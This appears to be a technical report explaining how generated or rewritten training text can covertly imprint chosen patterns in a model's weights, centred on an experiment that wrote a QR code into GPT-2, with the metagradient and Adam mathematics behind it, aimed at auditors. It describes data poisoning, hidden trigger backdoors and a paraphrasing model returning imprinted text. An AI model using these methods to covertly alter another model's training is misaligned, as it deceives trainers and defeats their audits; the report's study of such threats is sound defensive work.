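# How training data can covertly write chosen information into a model's weights, and how to audit for it

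## How training text changes a model's weights

In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues at Stanford (2026) trained a language model to rephrase Wikipedia articles so that training a second model, GPT-2, on the rephrased articles wrote a scannable QR code into its weights. The rephrased articles looked like ordinary encyclopedia prose.

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. Training runs text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the predictions improve, so anyone who controls the text has some control over the weights. In this report, an imprint is a chosen change that training data causes in a model's weights or behaviour. An imprint is covert if a person reading the data would not notice it. The target model is the model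 that trains on the data and receives the imprint.

### From text to loss

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, and replaces each one with its number on a fixed list. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a list of 50,257 tokens. In an example from Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, "Hello world" becomes 15496 and 995, but the same phrase with a space in front becomes 18435 and 995, so two texts that look identical to a reader may be different training data.

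At every position in a text, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that does come next. If that probability was 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it was 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Training averages the loss over a batch of text and changes the weights to lower that average. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next. They add that during training the model always predicts from the actual preceding text, not from its own earlier predictions. Whoever wrote the text therefore determined both the context the model predicts from and the token it is trained to predict at every position.

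### One step of SGD and one step of Adam

The gradient is a list with one number for each weight: the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, moves every weight a little way against its own entry in the list:

new weight = old weight − η × g

Here g is the weight's gradient and η (eta) is the learning rate, a small number that the trainer picks. ("Stochastic" refers to using a batch at a time instead of all the data.) With η = 0.001, a weight whose gradient is 0.5 moves by 0.0005, and one whose gradient is 0.00005 moves ten thousand times less.

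Most of what follows depends on a different rule, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square, and at step t it does the following:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²  
m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ), v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)  
new weight = old weight − η × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly older gradients fade from the averages; Kingma and Ba suggest 0.9 and 0.999. The third line corrects for both averages starting at zero. The constant ε, by default 0.00000001, prevents division by zero.

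Now take the very first step. The average m equals (1 − β₁)g, and the correction divides it by (1 − β₁), which leaves m̂ = g. In the same way v̂ = g². The weight therefore changes by

−η × g / (|g| + ε)

and unless g is itself about as small as ε, the fraction is very nearly +1 or −1. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) gives the same expression and describes it as roughly the sign of the gradient. In the example above, the weight with gradient 0.5 moves by 0.001 and the weight with gradient 0.00005 moves by 0.0009998. A ten-thousandfold difference has all but vanished, and what remains is a direction, up or down.

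Some versions of Adam add another small constant under the square root, which shrinks the steps from very small gradients. Thrush and colleagues set this constant to 10⁻⁹, so a gradient well below about 3 × 10⁻⁵ no longer produces a full step.

On later steps, the update also depends on earlier gradients. If a weight's gradient keeps the same value from batch to batch, m̂ / √v̂ stays at +1 or −1 and the weight moves by η at each step. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m̂ shrinks towards zero while v̂ does not, and the weight hardly moves. Kingma and Ba show that η is approximately the largest step in ordinary conditions (at their default settings, a weight whose gradient has been zero until now can move about three times as far), and that multiplying all the gradients by a constant doesn't change the steps. A small gradient therefore moves a weight about as far as a large one, provided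 that it is consistent. This is probably much of why the method of Thrush and colleagues at Stanford worked when Adam trained the target model and failed when SGD did. An auditor can't assume that a model was trained with Adam, though, because *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still recommends SGD with momentum, a version that averages recent gradients, as the baseline for people who want the best test performance.

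### The output layer

So far g has been just a number, but it has a simple formula for one part of the model, the part where the QR code was written.

By the time GPT-2 has passed a text through its twelve internal layers, it has boiled down everything before the current position to a vector h of 768 numbers. The output layer, also known as the LM head, is the matrix that turns h into predictions. It has one row of 768 weights for each token, or about 38.6 million weights in all. To score token v, the model multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in row v and adds up the products:

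z_v = w_v · h

An exponential then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Suppose that the correct next token is y. The loss is −log p_y, which is the same as −z_y + log Σ_u exp(z_u). To find how it responds to the score of some token v, differentiate. The second term gives p_v. The first gives −1 if v is the correct token and nothing otherwise. The gradient for the score is therefore p_v − 1 for the correct token and p_v for every other, a result that *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives in the same few lines. One step remains. Raising weight j in row v by a small amount raises z_v by that amount times h_j, so

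gradient of weight j in row v = (p_v − 1 if v is correct, p_v − 0 if not) × h_j

*From Projection to Prediction* (Dong and Chang, 2025) gives the formula with a sum over all the positions in the batch. Dong and Chang are NVIDIA engineers who needed the formula to write faster training code.

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the correct token's row moves towards h, and every other row moves away from h in proportion to the probability the model had given its token. Over a batch, each row accumulates the h vectors of the contexts that its token followed, minus a background term. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) proves this as a lemma while showing how to recover other people's training text from shared updates, which suggests how much information about the text an update carries.

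We can illustrate the point about word choice with a toy model that has three tokens, "big", "large" and "huge", and in which h has two numbers. The text so far is "The house was", for which h = (2, −1). The rows of the output layer are (0.8, 0) for "big", (0.5, −0.1) for "large" and (0.3, −0.1) for "huge". The scores are therefore 1.6, 1.1 and 0.7, and the probabilities are about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

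If the next word in the text is "big", the first factor for the "big" row is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Multiplying by h gives the gradient (−1, 0.5), and SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 (absurdly high, but easy to read) changes the row by (+0.10, −0.05). If the writer had put "large" instead, the first factor for the same row would be 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the change would be (−0.10, +0.05). The full set of changes, with Adam's first step at the same learning rate, is this:

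| Row | SGD, text has "big" | SGD, text has "large" | Adam, text has "big" | Adam, text has "large" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "big" | (+0.10, −0.05) | (−0.10, +0.05) | (+0.1, −0.1) | (−0.1, +0.1) |
| "large" | (−0.06, +0.03) | (+0.14, −0.07) | (−0.1, +0.1) | (+0.1, −0.1) |
| "huge" | (−0.04, +0.02) | (−0.04, +0.02) | (−0.1, +0.1) | (−0.1, +0.1) |

Replacing one word with a synonym, with no loss of meaning, makes four of the six weights move the opposite way. The writer can also control how the weights move by choosing the words before the blank, which determine h. A different opening that made the first number in h negative would make every weight in the first column move the opposite way, including the one in the row for "huge", a word that appears in neither text.

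A real batch contains many thousands of positions, and the sum of their contributions determines which way each weight moves. No single word decides the direction, but someone can shift the sum by making many small wording choices. A long article offers hundreds of places where two wordings would work equally well.

The toy example leaves out two complications. First, the error at the output also propagates back through h into the layers below, so the choice of a word changes weights throughout the model, not just the last matrix. Second, GPT-2 uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score the next token. The gradient of each row is therefore the sum of an input part and an output part, and the formula above covers only the output part.

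### Which weights can move

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token over an enormous corpus, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning is any later training that adapts the pretrained model to new data. If this training continues next-token prediction, as if the new text were added to the end of the corpus, Jurafsky and Martin call it continued pretraining. GPT-2 was trained this way in the QR experiment. Supervised fine-tuning in the narrower sense uses instructions paired with good responses, but Thrush and colleagues also use the term for training on their Wikipedia text. All of these use the same loss, so the formula for the output layer holds for each. The formula does not carry over directly to the reinforcement learning that often follows, where a model learns from rewards or preferences.

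Fine-tuning need not touch every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a popular way of saving memory, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe it as follows. The trainer freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains a small add-on beside it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α is a constant that scales the result. The number r is the rank. For a 768 by 768 matrix, which has 589,824 weights, an add-on of rank 8 has 12,288, or about 2%. But the add-on can change W only by a blend of r simple patterns, whereas full fine-tuning can change each weight separately.

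An imprint can reach only the weights that training updates. Nief and colleagues attached their add-ons to the model's internal layers. Training of this kind leaves the output layer unchanged, so no text can write a picture there, though the model's behaviour can still change.

### What an imprint aims at, and who could cause it

Some imprints are patterns in the weights themselves. The QR code, for example, is encoded in the signs of the changes to a small patch of the output layer. This suits Adam, which tends to turn gradients into signs. To see the code, a person needs the weights from before and after training and has to know where to look, since talking to the model would not reveal it.

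Other imprints are secret responses to secret prompts. The model behaves normally until it meets a particular phrase, and then it gives an answer that someone chose in advance. Ordinary testing misses this because no tester types the phrase. For the imprint to be covert, the phrase and the answer must also not appear together in the training text, where a reader could find them. An experiment by Thrush and colleagues comes close to this kind of target. They rewarded a text-writing model for data that would teach the target model a particular 32-character identifier, and the text-writing model learned to print the identifier in its text. The result shows a striking degree of control, but anyone searching the data would have found the string.

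The remaining target is a general disposition, such as a taste, bias or tone that affects answers to many questions. Nief and colleagues study a case of this called subliminal learning, in which a teacher model told to love cats writes only sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. A disposition shows up in normal use, but only as a change in how often the model gives certain answers, so finding it requires asking many times and comparing the results with those from the model before training. Nief and colleagues used 50 questions and collected 100 answers to each.

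The most obvious culprit in any of these cases is a data supplier, who selects or rewrites text before a trainer gets it. The supplier may have no contract with the trainer, since pretraining corpora include text crawled from billions of public web pages. Thrush and colleagues warn that adversaries could use methods like theirs for data poisoning, which means deliberately altering training data to change the resulting model.

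The owner of a text-generating model can also do this, though that is less obvious. In the Stanford experiments, the generator, the model that wrote the training text, received real Wikipedia articles and a plain request to rephrase them without changing the content. The goal came entirely from how the researchers had trained the generator, and neither the articles nor the request hinted at it. A company that sends clean documents to somebody else's model for paraphrasing could therefore get back text that carries an imprint, and checking the original documents would not reveal it.

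Training data may also change a model in a way nobody intended. A QR code won't get into a model by accident, and a specific answer to a specific phrase is nearly as unlikely to arise that way, but a disposition might. If a teacher model has a quirk that its owners never noticed, and they train a student on its output, the student may pick up the quirk. That would not be an imprint, because the definition requires a choice, but the trait would travel by the same route. Nief and colleagues count unexpected behaviour after fine-tuning as a concern alongside deliberate misuse. Finding such a trait shows an auditor that the data carried it, but not whether anyone put it there deliberately.

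## The experiment that wrote a QR code into GPT-2

The generator in the Stanford experiment was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a Meta chat model with about a billion weights, roughly ten times as many as GPT-2. Thrush and colleagues, who published the work in April 2026, trained GPT-2 on articles the generator had rephrased and checked how closely the changes in a small patch of GPT-2's weights matched a QR code. They then adjusted the generator so that its next texts would produce a closer match.

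### Two hundred updates

Each update of the generator began with 24,576 articles, many cut short to fit a length limit. The generator wrote four versions of each, at most 128 tokens long, for a total of 98,304 texts. A fresh copy of GPT-2 then trained on all of them by ordinary next-token prediction, using Adam, in 96 steps of 1,024 texts. Thrush and colleagues rewarded each text according to how much the match would have improved if that text had counted slightly more in training. They used the rewards to make the generator more likely to write the kinds of text that had scored well, then discarded the trained copy of GPT-2.

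During its 200 updates, the generator wrote 19.7 million texts, and the copies of GPT-2 trained for a total of 19,200 steps. The finished generator then wrote one more set of texts, and after GPT-2 trained on that set for 96 steps, the changes in its weights formed a QR code that scans. The generator sampled its words partly at random, as chat models usually do, so the effect did not depend on one exact wording of each article.

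This run took so much computing that Thrush and colleagues did it only once, and they did not test the generator on new articles. Their settings list as many passes through the articles as updates, so the generator seems to have rephrased the same 24,576 articles 200 times. The QR code may therefore depend partly on those particular articles. That would hardly matter to a supplier who sells a fixed set of documents and can prepare them in advance, but it would matter to the owner of a paraphrasing service, who can't know what customers will send.

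### Reading the picture out of the weights

The picture is in the top left corner of the output layer, in the first 21 weights of the rows for the first 21 tokens. In GPT-2's vocabulary these tokens are punctuation marks and the digits from 0 to 5, which turn up in almost any encyclopedia article. Each of the 441 weights stands for one square of the QR code. Let y be +1 or −1, depending on the colour that the square should have, and let d be the amount by which training changed the weight. The loss for that square is

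ln(1 + e^(−20yd))

and the generator's goal was to lower the average over the patch. A weight that has not moved contributes ln 2, or 0.693. The figure falls if the weight moves in the direction of y and rises if it moves the other way.

Thrush and colleagues do not say how far the weights moved, but their settings imply a limit. The learning rate was 0.000005, and a step of Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate at most. Over 96 steps, a weight could move by at most roughly 0.0005, and only if every step moved it in the same direction. After a move of that size, the loss for a square is 0.688 if the weight moved in the right direction and 0.698 if it moved in the wrong one. The loss curve is almost straight over this range, so the loss pushes a correct weight further in the right direction nearly as strongly as it pushes a wrong weight back, with no special priority for correcting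 the last few wrong squares.

To see the picture, a person subtracts each starting weight from the trained weight and keeps only the sign. A weight that fell from 0.1312 to 0.1309 gives the same square as one that fell only to 0.1311. This makes very small changes readable, although saving the weights at a lower precision could round some of them away. The person needs to know where to look and needs the starting weights, because the 441 trained weights in the corner of the matrix don't show the picture on their own. Anyone can download the starting weights of the original GPT-2, but those of a company's private model may exist only inside the company.

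### How little the code holds

The QR code can scan even if some of the 441 signs are wrong. PyQRCode, a Python library for making QR codes, offers four levels of error correction, which tolerate damage to about 7, 15, 25 or 30% of the code. Thrush and colleagues report that their code scans, which is a weaker claim than saying every sign is correct.

A QR code with 441 squares holds fewer than 441 bits of message. Some squares form fixed patterns that help a scanner orient the code, and the message skips over them, according to the documentation of php-qrcode, a similar library. The documentation also describes a 15-bit field with 5 bits of data and 10 of error correction. According to the tables in PyQRCode, a code of this size has room for 26 bytes, or 208 bits, shared between the message and its error correction. The message gets 152 bits at the lowest level of correction and 72 at the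 highest. Even 152 bits are enough for only 25 capital letters and digits, about the length of a short web address.

The 98,304 texts, at up to 128 tokens each, contain at most 12.6 million tokens. (The limit counts Llama's tokens, and GPT-2 may split the same text a little differently.) That is at least 647 texts for every bit of the message, and about 83,000 tokens per bit if every text reached the limit. An auditor should therefore not expect to find a single article that accounts for the message. Thrush and colleagues do not report these ratios, which are calculated here from the sizes of the data and the message.

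These numbers come from one run and are not limits. The experiment did not test how few texts would still produce a readable code, or how large a picture 98,304 texts could produce.

### A smaller picture: the number 67

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Thrush and colleagues used a smaller picture of the number 67, six pixels by seven, which takes up only 42 weights. This was small enough to run many times, and this time they tested the generator on articles it had not seen. Every test trained GPT-2 for 96 steps. When calculating the generator's rewards, they trained GPT-2 with either Adam or SGD, for 1, 8 or 96 steps. To keep the comparison fair, they gave each version the same total of 3.9 million texts, so the generator had 3,840 updates in the one-step version and only 40 in the 96-step version.

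Only Adam with 96 steps produced a perfect picture, on the second attempt. The first attempt came close, so the researchers trained the generator again on a different random sample of articles, and all 42 pixels came out right. Adam with fewer steps produced partly correct pictures. Thrush and colleagues describe the link between the number of steps and the score as weak, but longer calculations gave steadier results.

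Luck is not a serious explanation for the perfect picture, even allowing for two attempts. If each sign were a coin toss, all 42 would be correct about once in 4.4 trillion tries. The true odds are different because weights in the same row or column tend to move together. It is still uncertain how reliably the method works, since only one of the two attempts produced a perfect picture, and the QR code experiment, which was run once, adds little evidence.

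SGD did badly, even though Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates for it and kept the best, whereas they did not tune Adam at all. They tuned a simpler method in the same way, and it failed too. That method scored each whole set of texts by the picture it produced, without working out which texts had contributed.

The experiment does not show that a trainer could avoid such imprints by using SGD. In this test, the researchers used SGD both to calculate the rewards and to train the final model, so the generator was poorly prepared from the start. They did not report using SGD to train GPT-2 on texts from a generator prepared with Adam, which is the case such a trainer would face.

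Other conditions also favoured the pictures. The final model always had the same starting weights as the copies used to train the generator. It trained only on the generator's texts, and the researchers read its weights right after the 96 steps. They did not try to draw a picture in a larger model or test whether a picture survives further training. Commercial training would change most of these conditions.

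### Lower weights, other languages and an identifier

In another test, Thrush and colleagues targeted the whole output layer instead of the tiny part that a picture occupies. They trained the generator to lower the layer's L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Adam was again the only version that made reasonable progress, and the one-step version soon stopped improving. The change was small in every case, partly because 96 steps can't move the weights far. The researchers note that more training might produce a larger effect.

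Two more tests used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct as both the generator and the target model. Because this target is much larger than GPT-2, the researchers trained it for only one step per update. The goal of the first test was to make the target model better at predicting a German, Spanish, French or Italian translation of LAMBADA, a collection of short passages from stories. The articles were in English and the request to rephrase them did not mention translation, but after 120 updates the generator was writing in the right language in all four cases, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano.

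Thrush and colleagues also tried rewarding the generator for resembling the LAMBADA passages, using two measures of similarity, and for writing text that a language-identification program recognised as the right language. None of these rewards worked reliably. With the language-identification reward, the generator meant to learn Spanish ended up repeating "en el año" until it reached its length limit.

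The researchers then tested the language data under harder conditions than they had used for the pictures. They trained on 10 million tokens (about 150 steps at their batch size, instead of one), mixed in 10% ordinary web text, and switched to different training software. They also trained a second model, Llama 3.2 Base, which they had not prepared the generator for. The table gives the Spanish results as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.

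| Training text | Llama 3.2 Instruct | Llama 3.2 Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 204 | 163 |
| Ordinary web text | 210 | 161 |
| Rephrased articles, untrained generator | 218 | 145 |
| Rephrased articles, generator trained with Adam | 31 | 20 |
| Rephrased articles, generator trained with SGD | 54 | 34 |
| LAMBADA passages in Spanish | 18 | 14 |

The effect clearly survived all four changes. But the change of model was mild, since the Instruct model is a further-trained version of Base, and Spanish text unsurprisingly helps different models with Spanish. The result gives little reason to think that a pattern in a few hundred particular weights would carry over too.

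The SGD row is odder, because Thrush and colleagues say elsewhere that data from generators trained with SGD did not work, even when the final model trained with Adam. Here such data lowered the perplexity from 204 to 54, and Thrush and colleagues note that the texts were not in the right language. This looks like the closest thing in the paper to a covert change in behaviour, since a model got much better at Spanish from text that wasn't Spanish. But the paper prints none of these texts, and the judge's options included "Not Natural Language", so they may have looked strange to any reader. There may also be an ordinary explanation, because the Adam generator for Spanish wrote stories in English before it changed language. If the SGD generator got as far as the stories, the target model could have learned how such passages tend to go, which would help in any language.

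In the last test, the generator learned to print a 32-character identifier, a UUID, over 360 updates, but with SGD it never began to print any part of the identifier more often. Thrush and colleagues measured how much of the identifier appeared in the generator's output, but they did not report prompting the trained target model to produce it. The test is therefore good evidence that the rewards can steer a generator to a very specific output it was never shown, but weaker evidence about what the target model learned.

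### What the texts look like

For the QR run, the paper shows only the first of the 98,304 texts, which is about the life and career of a man named Jose Cabalum Sr. It looks normal, but one text is little evidence about the rest. There is more evidence for the other runs, because Thrush and colleagues print the generator's version of the same article at several points in its training.

For the number 67, the article is about Timo Gottschalk, a German rally co-driver. After four updates, the text is a readable biography except for a stray piece of computer code in the phrase "Voyaging toByteArray.round the ubiquitous Dakar Rally". After 16 updates, the output is a statement that no article is visible, followed by a request for one. After 28, the text describes Gottschalk as a firefighter and includes the phrase "asMuch triumphant". After 40, the last sample opens with a chatbot's offer to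 help, followed by a fluent account of his career in which the only obvious error is "a innovative".

Thrush and colleagues say that these texts still appear to be normal rephrasings of Wikipedia. That is fair by the standard of a small chat model. Nobody would take the texts for Wikipedia itself, and the details of Gottschalk's early career change from one version to the next, although the generator was asked to keep the content intact. But small models make such mistakes anyway, especially when they choose words at random. The paper doesn't show what the generator wrote before its training, so readers can't tell which oddities, if any, are related to the QR code. It also reports no test of whether people or software could tell the two kinds of text apart.

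Among the texts that lowered the norm, the article about Gottschalk starts coherently after eight updates but then trails off into phrases like "match cells bunnylegs". After 48 updates it is a string of unrelated words in several alphabets, and it stays that way up to the last sample, after 120, though Gottschalk's name reappears. The number of updates does not explain why this text became unreadable, since the text for the 67 was still readable after 40. However, each update in the 67 run drew on twelve times as many texts as each update in this one.

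In the language and identifier tests, the generator worked from an article about an Armenian politician, Vardan Bostanjyan. The Spanish version eventually becomes a story about two characters called Fátima and She Cruz and doesn't mention the politician. In the identifier test, early samples summarize the article, later ones give a row of zeros formatted like an identifier, and by update 209 they open with the real identifier, followed by a school mathematics problem. A reader would notice either change at a glance.

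So whether the texts were covert depended on the target, probably because some targets left more freedom in the choice of text than others. A QR code involves about 0.001% of the weights in the output layer, and ordinary prose can be worded in more than enough ways to move those few weights in the right directions. The norm depends on every weight in the layer, and ordinary prose may be poorly suited to lowering them all. The simplest text for training a model to predict a certain string is the string itself.

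Researchers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its original way of writing, but Thrush and colleagues set it to zero in every run, so nothing pushed the generator to stay readable. The gibberish therefore does not prove that lowering the norm requires gibberish, and the open identifier does not prove that a model can learn an identifier only by seeing it. The prose in the 67 run stayed readable even without the penalty.

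These experiments leave open whether inconspicuous texts can change a model's behaviour, the possibility that would worry an auditor most. A reader might well pass the texts that produced the pictures, but Thrush and colleagues did not measure whether those texts changed anything GPT-2 writes. When the target concerned the model's predictions, the resulting texts were conspicuous, apart from the unexplained SGD result. The researchers also did not try to plant a bias or a harmful behaviour, covertly or otherwise.

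## How text is chosen for its effect on the weights

To train the generator in the QR run, Thrush and colleagues had to work out whether each of the 98,304 texts in a training set had improved or worsened the picture. Their Dataset Policy Gradient method does this by differentiating through the training of the target model. Gradient matching takes less compute and skips the training run. It searches for text whose gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of another text, which is never included in the training data.

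### A reward for every text

Rewarding the generator for the quality of the picture after training would be simplest, but every text in a training set would get the same score, including those that made the picture worse. The simpler method that failed to draw the number 67 used this kind of reward. Helpful wording would stand out only after a great many training sets, each needing its own training run, and the whole QR run would have produced only 200 scores. Thrush and colleagues estimate that this approach could take thousands of times as much compute as ordinary reinforcement learning for a language model.

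They instead multiply the loss on each text i by a number wᵢ, its example weight. Every example weight is 1, so training goes on as usual, but it is now possible to ask how the result would differ if one of these numbers were slightly larger. Let Φ (phi) be the property of the trained model that the generator should raise. The reward for text i is then

rᵢ = ∂Φ / ∂wᵢ, calculated at w = 1

This is a metagradient, the gradient of a property of the trained model with respect to a choice made before training. Φ must be differentiable, meaning it changes smoothly as the model's weights change. The sign of a weight's movement jumps from −1 to +1, so the QR experiment couldn't count correct squares and used a smooth loss instead.

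Take a model with only two weights, and suppose that the first should rise and the second should fall. Φ can then be the first weight minus the second. SGD adds up the gradients of three texts and takes one step with a learning rate of 0.1:

| Text | Gradient | Change to the two weights | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −2) | (−0.1, +0.2) | −0.3 |
| B | (−1, −1) | (+0.1, +0.1) | 0 |
| C | (−2, 1) | (+0.2, −0.1) | +0.3 |

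Together the texts raise both weights by 0.2, so Φ does not change. If text C counted twice, the weights would change by +0.4 and +0.1, and Φ would rise by 0.3, as the reward for C predicts. Text B gets no reward because it moves the first weight in the right direction and the second weight equally far in the wrong direction.

Thrush and colleagues turn the rewards into an update using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO compares each text's reward with those of the other versions of the same article. If A, B and C were versions of one article, the update would make C more likely and A less likely. Since all the versions share a subject, the comparison favours particular wording regardless of subject. In its usual form, GRPO also divides the differences by their spread, so it still works when the rewards are tiny, as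 they tend to be at a learning rate of 0.000005.

The update changes weights that the generator uses for every article, so whatever patterns of wording distinguish text C from text A become slightly more common in all its texts, even though it will probably never write C again word for word. This may be why the QR code appeared even though the generator chose its words partly at random.

### Influence functions

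For one step of SGD, the reward has a simple formula, in which ∇Φ is the gradient of the target property and gᵢ is the gradient of the text:

rᵢ = −η ∇Φ · gᵢ

The dot multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products. A text gets a high reward if its gradient points away from ∇Φ, because training moves the weights against the gradient.

Statisticians had long used a similar calculation, the influence function, to ask how an estimate would change if one data point counted slightly more. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to machine learning. Their formula for the influence of a training example z on the loss for a test example is

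−∇L(test) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how each weight's gradient changes when any weight changes. Its inverse accounts for the other training examples, whose loss rises faster when the weights move in some directions than in others. Replacing H⁻¹ with the learning rate turns the formula into the one-step rule above, with the test loss as the property Φ.

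Koh and Liang assume that the model has trained until its loss can't fall any further, and that the loss has a single lowest point. Neither is true of GPT-2 after 96 steps. GPT-2 also has about 124 million weights, so its Hessian has about 15 quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the Hessian by calculating only its product with a given vector. They tested the estimates on a simple classifier of handwritten digits by removing training images one at a time and retraining. For the 500 images with the largest estimated influence, the predicted and actual changes matched closely.

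They also reversed the calculation to alter training images, too slightly for a person to see, so that a network's predictions on test images flipped. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to training documents in *Infusion*. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they found that editing 0.2% of the training data could compete with inserting explicit examples of the behaviour they wanted. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), however, *Infusion* changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effects in language models faded under longer training.

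Text is harder to edit this way than images because a word can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel's brightness can. The Dataset Policy Gradient avoids this problem by differentiating only with respect to the weight on each training example, which can take any value, and leaving the choice of words to the generator.

### Differentiating through a training run

The one-step rule leaves out all the training after a text's own batch. In the QR run, a text in the first batch changed the weights for the next 95 steps, and so changed all the later gradients. To account for this, Thrush and colleagues used a method from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025).

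Let s_t be the state of training after t steps. For SGD this is just the model's weights, but for Adam it also includes the running averages m and v. Each step calculates the next state from the current one and the example weights:

s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, w)

The calculation of the metagradient starts at the end of the run and works backwards:

A_T = ∂Φ / ∂s_T  
A_t = A_{t+1} · ∂h_t / ∂s_t  
metagradient = Σ A_t · ∂h_{t−1} / ∂w, summed over t = 1 to T

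A_t measures how much a small change in the state after step t would change the final Φ. The first line computes A_t for the final state. The second works backward one step at a time, using how each state depends on the previous one. The third multiplies A_t by the effect of the example weights on step t and sums over the steps. If each text appears in only one batch, its reward comes only from that batch's term in the sum.

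Suppose a model has a single weight, Φ is that weight, and the gradient of its loss rises by 2 for each unit the weight rises. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies any earlier change in the weight by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. A text with gradient g in the last batch changes Φ by −0.1g. Ten steps earlier, the same text would change the final Φ by only about 11% as much, because the later steps would undo most of its effect. At the QR run's much smaller learning rate, 96 steps with the same curvature would undo almost none of it.

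The backward calculation needs the states in reverse order, and storing them all takes a lot of space. At four bytes per number, one state of GPT-2 with Adam takes about 1.5 gigabytes, and all the states of a 96-step run take about 145 gigabytes. A model with a billion weights would need about 12 terabytes for every thousand steps. Differentiating the whole run at once with standard software takes even more space. Engstrom and colleagues note that this would store terabytes of intermediate results even for a small classifier of handwritten digits.

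Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves only a few training states and recreates the others as needed. It divides the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then repeats the training for the last segment from its saved state, dividing that segment in the same way, and continues until the last piece is short enough to keep in memory. After working backwards through that piece, it deletes those states and recreates the ones before them. For T steps, it stores about k × log_k(T) states and does as much training as 1 + log_k(T) complete runs. With about a thousand steps, k = 2 requires 20 saved states and the work of 11 runs, while k = 32 requires 64 saved states and the work of 3 runs. The result is still exact as long as the repeated training reproduces the original in every detail, including the order of the data and all random choices.

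Engstrom and colleagues found that even exact metagradients were often infinite or unhelpful for standard training routines, because small changes to the data had erratic effects on the trained model. In the example with a single weight, this would happen if each step multiplied a disturbance by 1.2 instead of 0.8. They call a routine metasmooth if its results change steadily with the data. To measure this, they train a model three times, shifting the data a little further in the same direction each time, and check whether the second shift moves the weights the same way as the first. They made an image classifier smoother, with little loss of accuracy, by widening the network and changing some of its internal scaling. A data supplier can't make such changes to somebody else's model. Thrush and colleagues don't mention making any to GPT-2, so a short run with a low learning rate may already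 be smooth enough.

Metagradients can also help select existing examples. Engstrom and colleagues gave each of 270,679 instruction examples a count, the number of copies to train on. They used the metagradient to estimate whether another copy would raise or lower the loss on a target task, then adjusted a random share of the counts to reduce that loss. A Gemma 2B model trained on the selected data scored 42.5% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 41.2% when trained on all the examples. They wanted a better model, but the same calculation would work for any other differentiable target, and each selected text would be genuine.

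They also used metagradients to lower a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78% by altering a small fraction of the training images. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%.

### Why Adam changes the rewards

Thrush and colleagues note that Adam adds terms to the metagradient even when training lasts only one step, but they do not write out those terms. The derivation below follows from the formula for Adam's first step and is not from their paper.

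For one of the model's weights, let G be the total gradient of the batch. Adam's first step changes the weight by −η × G / (|G| + ε). Raising the example weight of text i slightly changes G in proportion to gᵢ, the text's own gradient for that weight. Differentiating gives

effect of text i on the weight = −η × gᵢ × ε / (|G| + ε)²

Under SGD the effect would be −η × gᵢ. The extra factor is largest when G is zero and falls away quickly on either side. With the constant of 10⁻⁹ that the QR run added under the square root, the factor is approximately

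10⁻⁹ / (G² + 10⁻⁹)^(3/2)

which is about 31,600 when G is zero and about 1 when G is 0.001. (Without that constant, the derivative can become infinite or undefined at a weight that has had no gradient at all.)

This is because Adam's first step for each weight depends mainly on the sign of G. Adding one text can reverse the step if G is close to zero, but barely changes it if G is far from zero. A text's reward therefore comes mostly from weights for which the rest of the batch leaves G close to zero.

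Suppose that two weights should both rise, but the batch gives them gradients of 0.01 and 0.00001, so both will fall. Text P has a gradient of −0.001 for the first weight and zero for the second. Text Q has a gradient of zero for the first and −0.00001 for the second. With SGD, P's reward is 100 times Q's. With Adam and the settings of the QR run, Q's reward is about 270,000 times P's. Counting P twice would barely slow the first weight's fall, whereas counting Q twice would stop the second weight's fall, and counting it three times would make that weight rise.

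On later steps, Adam's averages include earlier gradients, and the contrast is less extreme. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derive the effect of one example at any step of AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly, in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* With the QR run's β values of 0.9 and 0.95, the immediate effect on a weight whose gradient has long been steady at g is about −η × 0.05 × gᵢ / |g|. If a text has the same gradient for two weights, it therefore moves the one whose usual gradient is ten times smaller about ten times as far.

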